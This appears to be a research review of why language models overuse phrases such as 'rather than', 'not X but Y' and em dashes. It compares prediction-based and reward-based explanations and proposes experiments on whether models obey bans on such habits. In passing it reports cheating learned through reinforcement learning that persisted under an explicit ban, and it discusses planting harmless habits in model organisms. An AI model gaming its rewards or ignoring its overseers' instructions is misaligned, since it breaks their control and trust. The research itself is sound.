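They also had models write papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. The human-written 2019 papers in this test contained "rather than" 0.11 times per 1,000 words. GPT-4o used it 0.08 times, GPT-5.6 Sol 1.62 times and GPT-6 Sol 1.98 times. Three recent Claude models, tested on fewer papers, ranged from 0.72 to 0.89. GPT-4o also went through next-token prediction and post-training, so those two steps don't produce the habit by themselves. Something in the data or the rewards must have changed after GPT-4o.

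Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin form *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y") in *Not X, but When*. Five commercial models answered 1,061 Chinese prompts and used the form 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as human writers. These multiples are rough because the human rate was calculated from 38 uses, in answers to different prompts from the models'.

Peng and colleagues also asked whether each contrast was needed. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful to someone who has just upgraded the CPU without success. It is unneeded if nobody has mentioned the CPU, or if the answer has already ruled it out. Of 307 contrasts by the models, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, 45.9% were useful and 1.3% were wrong. About a third of the 33 human contrasts were unneeded. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled the models' contrasts, and people then reviewed the labels. Two people with linguistic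 training agreed on only 77 of 100 cases, so the categories leave room for judgment.

### What judges preferred

Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four public preference datasets. The table shows how each phrase changed the odds that the judge chose an answer, after adjusting for length. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Dataset | Judge | "rather than" | "X, not Y" | "not X but Y" | "instead of" |
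|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 1.24 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 1.37 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| HelpSteer3 | People | 1.24 | 1.35 | 1.25 | 1.31 |

People favored "rather than" more than the AI judges did. These preferences are modest, but tuning can enlarge them. The logarithm of each value is the score advantage of answers with the phrase, so under the reward-training formula, tuning multiplies the odds of the phrase by the value raised to the power of 1/β. With β = 0.1, a value of 1.09 multiplies the odds by about 2.4, and a value of 1.37 by about 23. A small preference could therefore produce a sevenfold rise.

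That calculation assumes judges responded to the phrase itself. But answers with "rather than" may also have been more careful or specific, and the analysis adjusted only for length. The preferences also don't match the changes in papers very well. People favored "instead of" about as much as "rather than", yet "instead of" became rarer. GPT-4o disfavored "X, not Y", which rose steeply. The mismatch isn't decisive, because the companies whose models have the habit use preference data that outsiders can't inspect.

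The evidence for the Mandarin form is weaker. Peng and colleagues found it in 86 chosen and 75 rejected answers among 271,958 pairs from Tülu 3, and in 253 chosen and 200 rejected answers among 376,910 pairs from OLMo 2. After they adjusted for length and the share of Chinese text, the odds ratios were 0.95 and 1.04, both compatible with no preference.

### What reward models score highly

Different answers to a prompt differ in many ways at once, but editing one phrase in a single text isolates the effect of that phrase. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences from papers, such as "we use the largest configuration rather than summing across all configurations". They scored each sentence as written, with the "rather than" clause deleted, and with that clause replaced by one of the same length that contained no contrast. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the replacements. The table shows the average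 differences in score.

| Reward model | Original over deleted | Replacement over deleted | Original over replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.26 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 1.7B | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 1.54 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 2.46 | 1.33 | 1.13 |

All four models scored the original higher than the shorter sentence, but adding any clause of that length would have produced 54% to 70% of the gain. The remaining advantage is large enough to matter. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.26-point advantage corresponds to a 56% chance of being preferred, and a 1.13-point advantage corresponds to a 76% chance.

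Even this advantage may come from the original clauses being more informative than the replacements, rather than from the contrast. Each original clause was written to fit its paper's argument, while Claude had to invent the replacement. For sentences from 2019, only two of the four reward models clearly preferred the original to the replacement.

Peng and colleagues tested five reward models on whole answers. They first reversed the order of the contrast, turning "not X, but Y" into "Y, not X" without changing the content. Even where the contrast was unneeded, three of the models scored the original order higher in 68.3% to 76.8% of untied comparisons. A fourth showed a weak preference for the original order, and the fifth, InternLM2, preferred the reversed order. Among pairs that a separate model rated equal in quality, the same three still scored the original order higher in 73.1% to 78.3%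 of untied comparisons. Ties were common. Skywork, one of the three, scored the original higher 30 times and the reversed version higher 11 times, with 26 ties.

A preference for one order can't explain why a model writes so many contrasts, because both orders contain a contrast. Deleting X and keeping only Y tests this more directly. On pairs of equal quality, three of the five reward models preferred the version with the contrast in 68% to 69% of untied comparisons, and the other two were close to even. Part of this preference may again be for length, because deletion shortens the text and Peng and colleagues did not test a replacement of equal length.

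Developers also use chat models as judges, and the two that Peng and colleagues tested did not distinguish useful contrasts from those that nothing in the context called for. On their scale, 0.5 is a tie and 0.75 is a slight preference for the original. Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 0.632 for keeping useful contrasts and 0.630 for keeping needless ones. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged only 0.519 for needless contrasts, but it also made no measurable distinction between the two kinds. In one answer, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title denied that the title was just about finally winning, which nobody had suggested. A judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but preferred it because it "reads smoothly and passionately". If developers use such judges to select training answers, needless contrasts will be rewarded as much as useful ones.

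### The effect of asking for honesty

Zamaraeva and colleagues suspect that the contrast spreads because post-training rewards answers that seem honest and careful. A model can easily seem careful by naming a stronger claim and declining to make it, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism".

UltraFeedback randomly chose an instruction, such as to be helpful or to be honest, for each of its 256,000 answers. Compared with the instruction to be helpful, the instruction to be honest raised the odds of "rather than" by 15% and of "not X but Y" by 34%, but lowered the odds of "not only X but Y", which strengthens a claim, by 32%. The random assignment means that the instruction caused these changes. However, the models date from 2023, the effect on "rather than" is small, and an instruction in a prompt is different from a reward in training. The instruction to state a confidence level,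 which also asks for caution, did not raise the odds of any of these phrases.

Criticism has a similar effect on newer models. When Claude models and GPT-6 Sol revised their own papers after a critical review, the share of "rather than" phrases used to decline a stronger claim rose from 10.6% to 22.7% for Claude and from 6% to 26% for GPT-6 Sol. None of 50 uses of the phrase from 2019 served this purpose.

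If models use the contrast to limit claims, a model that stops using one wording may adopt another. In GPT-6 Sol's revisions of papers based on 2019 abstracts, "rather than" fell slightly, from 1.98 to 1.84 uses per 1,000 words, while "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. But direct swaps seem uncommon. When the Claude models removed "rather than" from a sentence, they replaced it with another contrast in only 29 of 158 cases. Nobody had told these models to avoid the phrase, so a real ban might cause more substitution.

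### Following a habit through the training stages

Zamaraeva and colleagues also had Tülu 3 8B write papers at three stages. Its rate of "rather than" per 1,000 words was as follows.

| Source of titles and abstracts | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 papers | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| 2026 papers | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.21 |

Neither DPO nor reinforcement learning added the habit, even though Tülu 3's preference data slightly favored "rather than". The papers were short, and each checkpoint used the phrase only 21 to 26 times in its first drafts, so a small increase could have gone unnoticed, but an increase to GPT-6 Sol's level would have been obvious. A preference in the data therefore doesn't always produce a habit in the model, and the habit in commercial models probably comes from something in their own data or rewards.

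Peng and colleagues compared 12 checkpoints from five families of open models. The table shows the change in the Mandarin contrast per 10,000 characters at each stage.

| Family | Base model to SFT | SFT to DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMath | +0.015 | not tested |
| Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 | +0.019 | +0.154 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.077 | +0.124 |
| MiMo | +0.131 | not tested |
| InternLM2 | +0.165 | not tested |

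All seven changes are increases, but they are small compared with the commercial models' rates of 1.10 to 3.13 on the same measure. The OLMo 2 increase at SFT becomes a decrease if answers cut off at the length limit are excluded, and repetition within a few answers accounts for much of the MiMo increase. The two DPO results are not independent, because OLMo 2's preference data includes almost all of Tülu 3's prompts.

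After DPO, Tülu 3 8B used more Mandarin contrasts in chat answers but did not use "rather than" more often in English papers. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the tasks differ and both counts are small. Other habits can become less common after tuning. For example, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used a few em dashes, and the tuned version used none.

When a pattern becomes more common during SFT, it is hard to tell whether next-token prediction or reward is the cause. The model learns the pattern by next-token prediction, but the training examples may contain habits that an earlier model learned from rewards, as probably happened with OpenAI's goblins.

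Boggia's essay *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) describes two attempts to train the contrast out of a model's Italian. DPO on 570 pairs raised the contrast's rate from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words, while SFT on 797 plainly worded answers, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cut it from 75.4 to 1.7. The difference may come from the small datasets and particular settings. Boggia did not formally check whether the retrained model's answers had kept their meaning.

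### Overused words and human raters

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared training stages and tested human taste. They had the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the instruct model, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The exact multiples mean little, since 0.6 per million is about one occurrence in the whole sample. But the instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors had.

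The two versions differ in both SFT and DPO. Juzek and Ward attribute the change to human feedback because they know of no evidence that instruction tuning causes overuse, but they did not test an SFT checkpoint. Their comparison therefore shows that the change arose in post-training, but not which stage caused it.

To test the role of human taste directly, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people from countries like those where AI companies often hire raters. Each person chose between pairs of abstracts of similar content and length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. In the 4,039 choices left after excluding careless participants, people preferred the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time, a small but statistically significant preference.

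Under the reward formula with β = 0.1, a preference of this size multiplies the odds by about 2.6. That is far less than the increase in "nuanced", and the preference for any single word was presumably smaller still, because each pair differed in several words. People chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". These raters seemed to dislike the word that rose most, perhaps because they already associated it with AI. The experiment suggests that people generally prefer this kind of vocabulary, but it can't explain the most extreme cases.

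### Why a taste for familiar text blurs the two accounts

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters have a *typicality bias*, a preference for familiar and predictable text. They write the score of an answer y as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α × log π₀(y)

Here r_true(y) is the answer's real quality, π₀(y) is the probability the base model gives that answer, and α is the strength of the bias. The base model's probability is a measure of how familiar the text is.

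Researchers compared 6,874 pairs of answers from the HelpSteer dataset in which both answers had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more probable answer more helpful. The estimated strength of this preference, α, was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. Some of the preference may be justified, because equally correct answers can still differ in quality, and familiar wording can be easier to understand.

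Putting the biased score into the reward-training formula gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The bias appears as a higher power of the base model's own probability because exp(α × log π₀(y)/β) equals π₀(y)^(α/β). For two equally good answers, this comes down to

log-odds after tuning = (1 + α/β) × log-odds before tuning

The estimate of 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues fitted it to probabilities per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. A hypothetical example still shows the effect. Suppose α/β is 1 and, given two equally good answers, the base model chooses the one with a certain pattern 80% of the time. Tuning doubles the log-odds, which raises the share to 94%. A prohibition that subtracts 3 from the log-odds in both models would leave the pattern in 17% of the base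 model's answers and 44% of the tuned model's.

Both accounts are right about this pattern. The training text already made it likely, and the reward made it more persistent. The two effects multiply, so there is no single way to say how much of the pattern each one caused. Without the raters' bias, the pattern would stay at 80%. If the base model had been equally likely to write either answer, there would have been no existing preference for the bias to amplify. Comparing a base model with its tuned version would show evidence for both accounts, and correcting the raters' bias would reduce the pattern without removing its original source in the training text.

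The bias can't explain every habit, because it makes the less likely of two equally good answers even rarer. In the same example, a pattern that starts at 20% falls to 6%. A word like "nuanced", which is rare in the base model, should therefore have become rarer, unless SFT had first made it common or it was already the most likely choice in certain places. Tuning also doesn't always narrow a model's output, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also found models that were too varied.

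Tuning can also make one answer dominant without erasing the alternatives, which a suitable prompt can still bring out. When Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, the models mostly gave a few answers, such as California and Texas. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 for several answers with a probability for each, the probabilities were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text. In creative writing, prompts of this kind produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as ordinary requests.

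### From the source of a habit to obedience

Boggia attributes the contrast habit to promotional web text and, probably more, to human feedback, but calls this attribution "inferential". The attribution extends earlier work by Juzek and Ward from single words to a whole construction. Boggia's measurements compare human writing with tuned models but not with a base model. Zamaraeva and colleagues likewise call their explanation a conjecture.

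Boggia's own counts also complicate the explanation. Claude models used the contrast about twice as often as people did in speeches, but only about a fifth as often in informal answers to questions. Raters mostly judge answers to requests, so a general reward for the contrast should have made the models use it more than people did in those answers too. Neither difference would remain significant after a correction for testing seven genres.

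None of these tests of where a habit comes from measured whether a model stops when told to. A reward model that scores answers with a contrast higher after an ordinary prompt might score them lower after a prompt that forbids the contrast. Neither Peng and colleagues nor Zamaraeva and colleagues scored answers to such prompts.

Boggia also ran a small, separate test of whether models follow an instruction to avoid the contrast. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, three sizes of Claude, wrote Italian texts with and without a line telling them to write affirmatively and avoid several forms of it. The line cut the rate of contrasts by 72% in speeches and 70% in argumentative essays. The 48% fall in promotional texts could be due to chance. The rates for Sonnet and Opus dropped to zero, while Haiku's roughly halved. Each percentage compares 12 texts written with the line to 12 written without it. Every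 text was a first answer, so the conversation contained no earlier contrasts for the models to copy.

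## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers have mostly either traced the origin of a model's habit or told a model to stop, but separating the explanations requires doing both in the same experiment. The five designs below all measure suppression, defined as a pattern's log-odds without a prohibition minus its log-odds with one. To control for priming, each design also needs a prompt that mentions the pattern without forbidding it, such as "Em dashes are long punctuation marks".

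### The same prohibition at every training stage

A researcher collects several hundred human-written passages and cuts each one just before an em dash. For the base version of one open model and every later checkpoint, the researcher records the probability of a dash at that point, with and without a prohibition on em dashes at the start. This compares all the checkpoints at the same places without requiring them to write anything. Counting em dashes in freely written essays would not work, because a base model may ignore the request for an essay or drift off the topic.

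Suppose the averages came out as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Checkpoint | Log-odds without the ban | Suppression | Log-odds with the ban | Probability with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −4 | 1 | −5 | 0.7% |
| After SFT | −4 | 3 | −7 | 0.1% |
| After DPO | −1 | 3 | −4 | 1.8% |

The ban suppresses dashes as strongly after DPO as before, and dashes return only because DPO made them more likely in the first place. The last column alone suggests that DPO made the model less obedient, but if it had, the suppression would have weakened.

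If the prediction account is right, the base model already makes the dash likely or suppresses it only weakly, and later training stages don't worsen either problem. If the reward account is right, the dash's log-odds rise or its suppression weakens during DPO or reinforcement learning. A rise during SFT would be ambiguous, since rewards may have shaped the SFT examples.

The prompt format is a confound because a base model has not learned to treat the chat template as a conversation. Every checkpoint should therefore get the same plain-text prompt, preceded by a few documents in which writers obey similar requests. The researcher can then repeat the test on the tuned checkpoints with their normal template. The test passages should also include places where a dash would fit but the writer used a comma, because passages cut just before a dash all come from writers who wanted one.

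The chosen model may also lack the habit. Ten of the 12 open checkpoints that Peng and colleagues tested used the Mandarin contrast less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 for human writers and 2.38 to 8.68 for commercial models on the same kinds of task. A researcher can measure even a rare pattern using fixed texts, but a pattern that never became common can't show how a stubborn habit develops. The researcher should therefore look first for patterns that did become more common in the chosen model.

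Many open models are suitable for these experiments. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists complete series of checkpoints for OLMo 2, at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and for OLMo 3. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) provides checkpoints from every major training stage of a 16-billion-parameter model, including the separate phases of next-token training. Pooling different families requires care because their training stages don't always match. *Coopshift* (2026) compares base, SFT and "aligned" checkpoints from seven families, but the aligned checkpoint comes from DPO in four of them and from reinforcement learning in the other three. InternLM2 also has two candidate base models, and its SFT version descends from only one of them.

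Existing comparisons of checkpoints count habits at each stage of training, but they don't measure how often those habits persist when the model is told to avoid them.

### Habits of equal strength and different origin

Any habit is hard to suppress if it is common enough. The next experiment therefore compares habits that are equally common in one model but have different origins. Some should already be common in the base model and have no effect on the reward model's score. Others should be rare in the base model, become common after tuning, and raise the score. To measure a habit's effect on the score, the researcher can replace the pattern with neutral wording of equal length and score both versions, as Zamaraeva and colleagues did with "rather than". The researcher then gives the model the same kind of instruction to avoid each habit.

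The reward-training formula makes a surprising prediction here. Let A be the score advantage of answers with the rewarded pattern under an ordinary prompt, and A_ban their advantage when the prompt forbids the pattern. If the ban would have lowered both habits equally before tuning, then

log-odds of the rewarded habit under the ban − log-odds of the inherited habit under the ban = (A_ban − A) / β

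If the advantage is 0.3 with or without the ban, the difference is zero and the two habits are equally hard to suppress. If the reward model accounts for the ban and the advantage drops to 0.1, then with β = 0.1 the rewarded habit's log-odds end up 2 lower, so it is easier to suppress. It would be harder to suppress only if the ban increased its advantage, which is implausible, or if real training departed from the formula.

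If the habits were equally hard to suppress, the result would fit both accounts and would show that a habit's origin matters only because it affects how common the habit becomes. If the rewarded habits were harder to suppress, reward training must do something besides making them common, such as teaching the model to give bans less weight.

Baseline probabilities have to be matched closely. Rana measured the baseline probability of 3,846 candidate prompts and selected 2,500, spread as evenly as possible over five ranges. These ranges are too wide for this purpose. The top one, from 0.8 to 1, includes both 0.9 and 0.999, which are log-odds of 2.2 and 6.9. Prompts are also scarce in the three middle ranges, which held between 146 and 282 each, compared with more than 900 in each outer range.

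Habits also differ in how easy they are to replace. A comma can replace most em dashes, but a character in a story needs some name, so the researcher should compare names with names and connecting phrases with connecting phrases. Even then, the researcher can only infer a habit's origin from the checkpoints and the reward model. If the researcher deliberately trains a habit into the model, its origin is known.

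### One planted habit, two training methods

One experiment trains models to repeat a harmless pattern unrelated to answer quality, such as mentioning a lantern. The starting model must already do this occasionally so that reinforcement learning has something to reward. From the same checkpoint, one group of models is trained with SFT on answers that mention lanterns, and another with reinforcement learning that gives an extra point for each answer that mentions one. The SFT examples can be the starting model's own answers that mention lanterns, which keeps the two groups' texts similar. Neither group sees a ban during training. Once both groups mention lanterns in about 60% of their answers, the researcher tells them not to.

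If only the default rate matters, both groups will mention lanterns equally often after being told to stop. If reward itself makes a habit harder to stop, the reinforcement learning group will mention them more often. A third group could get the same reward, plus a penalty for mentioning lanterns in response to the 10% of training prompts that forbid them. If this group still broke the ban, a lack of suitable training could not be the whole explanation.

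Suppose that under the ban, 10% of answers still mention a lantern in the reinforcement learning group and 5% in the SFT group. From a default of 60%, these are suppressions of 2.60 and 3.35. The standard formula for the number of texts needed from each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.10 and 0.05, and p is their average, 0.075. The value 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance (the *power* of the test) of detecting a real difference of this size. The numerator is 1.086 and the denominator is 0.0025, so each group needs about 435 independent texts.

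Texts written from the same prompt are not independent, so Rana calculated uncertainty by resampling whole prompts. With m texts per prompt and a correlation of ρ between texts from the same prompt, the required number of texts grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 16 texts per prompt and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 4, so each group needs 1,740 texts from 109 prompts. Giving both groups the same prompts offsets part of this increase, because differences between prompts then largely cancel out.

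These figures are enough to compare two particular models, but two runs of the same training method can also differ. In the reinforcement learning experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the rate of cheating under an explicit ban had a standard deviation of 8.7 points between runs. With that much variation, detecting a 5-point difference between methods would take almost 50 training runs per method. If the standard deviation were 3 points, which is more plausible for rates near 10%, about seven runs per method would be enough.

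Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, have already built much of what this experiment needs. They trained two small open models to have three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military, using seven methods based on SFT or DPO. By adjusting the learning rate and the amount of data, they kept the frequency of each habit in nearly all versions within 6 percentage points of a reference version. They then tested whether tools that examine a network's internal activity could detect the habit, and found that this depended strongly on the training method even when the habit was equally common. They did not use reinforcement learning or measure whether the habits persisted after the models were told to stop.

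A gap of 6 points between the groups' defaults may be too wide for the lantern experiment. If one group's default were 66% instead of 60%, the same suppression of 2.60 would leave lanterns in 12.6% of its answers instead of 10%. That increase is half the difference the experiment is meant to detect. The problem is worse for stronger habits, since defaults of 90% and 96% differ by 0.98 in log-odds, more than the 0.75 between the two suppressions in the example. The researcher should therefore plant a habit of moderate strength and match the groups in log-odds.

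Models with equal default rates can still differ in how much the training damaged them. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that both showed a planted behavior about 71% of the time, although one had started repeating itself in ordinary conversation. A model in that state might break any ban. In the paper's experiments, DPO kept models closer to the original than SFT did. Averaging a trained model's weights with the original's also undid some of the damage, and changing the proportions of the average would give researchers another way to match default rates. Every group should also get a ban on a pattern that nobody planted, because a difference on lanterns means little if the groups also differ on that pattern.

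Models with similar outputs can have different amounts of internal damage. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) found that a model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier skills and internal circuits than one trained with SFT, even though its outputs had moved further from the original model's. If one group of models is more resistant to being told to stop, the cause could therefore be wider disruption of the network that ordinary tests of chat quality miss.

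Zhao and colleagues found that a contrary instruction curbed the behavior planted by SFT but not the cheating learned through reinforcement learning. Their comparison resembles this experiment, but the behaviors, default rates and instructions all differed, so the contrast is only weak evidence about the training methods. A better start would be to add a ban to the prompts of the 61 models that Szablewski and colleagues released, which would compare SFT with DPO without any new training.

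### Cleaning the earlier answers

Testing for copying requires changing the assistant's earlier drafts while keeping the instruction and the network fixed. The researcher takes conversations in which the assistant has written three drafts full of em dashes and the user then says, "Do not use em dashes in the next draft." A second version of each conversation has commas and full stops in place of the dashes, with the user's messages unchanged. The model writes the next draft from each version, once with the instruction and once without it.

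The full comparison has four cells. The invented log-odds below are for a dash at the first place where one would fit, with probabilities in brackets.

| | Original drafts | Cleaned drafts |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1 (73%) | −2 (12%) |
| Instruction to stop | −2 (12%) | −5 (0.7%) |

In this example, the old dashes add 3 to the log-odds, and the instruction subtracts 3 whether the model reads the original drafts or the cleaned ones, so the two effects add. If the instruction subtracted only 1 with the original drafts and 3 with the cleaned ones, the old dashes would also be weakening the instruction's effect. If cleaning the drafts made no difference, copying could not explain the failure, and the cause would be a default habit.

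The experiment should measure the first opportunity for a dash separately, because a dash in the new draft can be copied later in the same draft. Removing dashes from the earlier drafts may also make their prose plainer in other ways. A control version with an equal number of unrelated punctuation changes would show how much this matters. "Stop using em dashes" makes little sense after three drafts without any, so the request should refer only to the next draft.

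This experiment tests only for copying, which is one part of the prediction account. Repeating the experiment at every training stage would show whether rewards contribute. If dashes in earlier answers raised the log-odds of a new dash by 1 in the base model and by 3 after preference optimization, tuning would have strengthened the model's tendency to stay consistent with those answers.

Researchers have already tested deleting or summarizing a model's earlier replies, but they measured accuracy and general quality, not whether the model obeyed a ban on a style. Researchers can also run the cleaning experiment on commercial models, because API users supply the earlier conversation themselves and can edit it.

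### Training obedience on some patterns and testing others

The last experiment tests whether better training would solve the problem for patterns outside the training data. The researcher chooses, for example, 40 patterns with baseline probabilities from 1% to 90% and divides them into two sets with matching baselines. The researcher then uses preference optimization on one set to teach the model to prefer answers that obey a ban over answers that break it, and tests the model with bans on the other set. OLMo 2 would suit this experiment because its four sizes all have the same series of checkpoints.

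As before, the reward account predicts better suppression of untrained patterns at every baseline, while the prediction account predicts less improvement for likely patterns than for unlikely ones. If this gap shrinks as models grow from 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, that would point to a weakness of small models. If it stays the same at every size, even with more numerous and more varied training examples, that would be the best evidence for a lasting limit.

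Larger models may learn more from the same number of examples, so the comparison should use versions that obey equally well on the trained patterns. Training could also make the patterns rarer everywhere, which would reduce violations without improving obedience. To rule this out, the researcher should measure the default rates again and check that the model still uses a pattern on request. The test should also include withdrawn bans, because training for obedience can increase relapse, as it did in the experiment whose repair used 931 preference pairs.

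*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) addresses a small part of this question. It describes a model that can reason in Greek or English and was trained with reinforcement learning on 2,000 prompts, 400 of which told it to override its default language. On new prompts, the trained model switched from Greek to English on request 48.8% of the time, short of a target of 60% set in advance, and from English to Greek 84.7% of the time. A version trained with random rewards stayed at its starting level. Rewarding a model for obeying overrides can therefore fall short of the goal. Training and testing used only language overrides, so the result doesn't show whether obedience carries over to other defaults, or whether more training would have reached the target.

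### Removing a pattern without an instruction

Developers can also remove a pattern without asking the model to avoid it. The bluntest method is to block tokens during sampling, for example by setting a logit bias of −100. This often blocks too much. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) give the example of "catatonic", which a model may write as "cat" followed by "atonic", so blocking the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it. When they blocked 8,000 overused words and phrases this way in Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, its writing quality score fell from 68 to 28 out of 100.

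Their alternative, the Antislop Sampler, lets the model write until a complete forbidden phrase appears. The software then goes back to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. The new probability is

new probability = old probability × 10^(−10s)

where s, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the ban. At full strength, the sampler removed every listed phrase without lowering the writing score. It also removed the "It's not X, it's Y" contrast from a smaller model's text, or at least every form that the search patterns could recognize. The constant backtracking is slow, and reduced the speed of writing by 69% with 1,000 forbidden phrases and 96% with 8,000.

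A weaker setting can still let through a suppressed word if the alternatives are much less likely. Suppose a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the next candidate, "Mural", only 0.0005. With s at 0.2, the sampler cuts "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" is only a twentieth as likely, and a filter excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the best one, so the model writes "Tapestry".

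Paech and colleagues also trained the model itself to avoid the phrases. Their method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), trains on the points where a forbidden phrase was about to begin. It lowers the score of the phrase's first token, raises the scores of several good alternatives, and keeps the rest of the vocabulary close to its original scores. Training on an example stops once the alternatives are ahead by a set margin. With lists of 2,000 to 8,000 phrases, FTPO removed 83% to 92% of their uses and kept the writing score within about a point of the original 67.8. DPO on the same examples removed 81% to 82% and lowered the writing score to between 54.6 and 63.0. In a test of FTPO without the stopping rule, training removed 98% of uses, but the writing score fell to 19.6 and the model began repeating single words.

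These results show that a network can largely stop using thousands of habitual phrases with little measurable loss of quality. That counts against the view that a model must write worse to comply, at least for phrases that have easy substitutes. However, language models scored the writing, mainly for problems such as incoherence and repetition, so human readers might notice other losses.

Removing a habit by retraining doesn't show where the habit came from. It also doesn't show that a model can follow a request to stop, because the model wasn't given one. Paech and colleagues write that instructions have limited effect on such phrases, but they didn't include an instruction among the methods they compared. Listing the phrases to avoid in the model's prompt, without retraining it, would fill this gap and show how much of retraining's effect a request can achieve.

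### How much else an instruction changes

*PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) compared instructions with training, but for producing a behavior instead of avoiding it. The researchers sampled a billion short answers from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, and kept those that contained a chosen feature, such as an em dash or a goblin. They then tested whether other methods could produce the same kinds of answer with less compute.

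One prompt asked for a review of *The Old Man and the Sea*, and 2.5% of the model's responses contained an em dash. Goblins appeared in about one response in 9,000. The table compares a direct instruction with SFT on the model's own answers that had the feature. The last column gives the KL divergence of the resulting answers from the model's natural answers with the same feature, where zero is a perfect match.

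| Feature | Method | Answers with the feature | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | Instruction | 11% | 12.0 |
| Em dash | SFT | 18% | 0.3 |
| Goblin | Instruction | 11% | 18.2 |
| Goblin | SFT | 19% | 3.0 |

The instruction told the model to use an em dash in its first sentence, but the model used one in only 11% of answers. Those answers also differed from the ones in which the model used an em dash without being told to. A divergence of 12 means a typical answer was about e^12, or 160,000, times as likely under the instruction as among the natural answers with a dash. SFT came much closer to the natural answers, but finding enough examples and training on them took several million runs of the model, whereas the instruction required no preparation.

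Instructions sometimes produce a feature more often than training does. On a prompt about social networks, an instruction to mention ChatGPT worked 70% of the time, compared with 40% for SFT, but the instructed answers were again much further from the natural ones. Xun and colleagues also tried instructions on two models with about 30 billion parameters, where the instructions also changed the answers a great deal. These tests used few prompts and had no fine-tuning for comparison, so they don't show whether the gap between the methods narrows in larger models.

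The same measurement would work for prohibitions. Under a perfect ban, the model would write the same pattern-free answers it already writes without the ban, in the same relative proportions. For the book review, resampling until an answer has no em dash takes 1.03 tries on average, so natural answers for comparison are easy to collect. They are harder to collect for long texts. If only one essay in 50 has no dash, it takes 50 tries on average, which is why the Antislop Sampler corrects a single phrase at a time. Adding this comparison to the five experiments would show whether a model that obeys a ban changes only the pattern or much of the rest of the answer too.

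### Which experiments need unreleased models

Researchers can run all five experiments on open models, but tracing the best-known habits requires material that companies keep private. Freeburg proposes comparing base and tuned versions in a family where tuning increased the use of em dashes. For the OpenAI and Anthropic models, this would require unreleased base weights, and comparing a rewarded habit with an inherited one would also require the companies' reward models or preference data. The best substitute is DeepSeek V3, which also kept using em dashes after being told not to and has a public base version. Outsiders can remove the pattern from earlier answers in a commercial model's conversations, but they usually see only the model's output and must estimate probabilities by counting how often the pattern appears.

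The possible results would have the following implications.

| Experiment | Possible result | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Same ban at every stage | Suppression is weak in the base model and stays weak | Prediction is the source, and tuning did not correct it |
| Same ban at every stage | The pattern becomes more likely during DPO or reinforcement learning, with suppression unchanged | Rewards made the habit common but did not reduce obedience |
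| Same ban at every stage | Suppression falls during DPO or reinforcement learning | Reward training weakened obedience itself |
| Equal habits, different origins | Both kinds resist equally | Origin matters only through how common the habit became |
| Equal habits, different origins | Rewarded habits resist more | Reward training adds resistance beyond making a habit common |
| Planted habit | The reinforcement learning group resists more, and obeys other bans equally well | Learning a habit through rewards makes it more stubborn |
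| Planted habit | Both groups resist equally | At equal default rates, the training method matters little |
| Cleaned answers | Violations fall to the level of a first answer | Copying causes the extra failures in long conversations |
| Cleaned answers | Violations stay the same | A default habit is responsible |
| Obedience training | Improvement carries over to likely and unlikely patterns | Models had lacked suitable training |
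| Obedience training | Likely patterns improve less, but the gap shrinks in larger models | The limit belongs mainly to small models |
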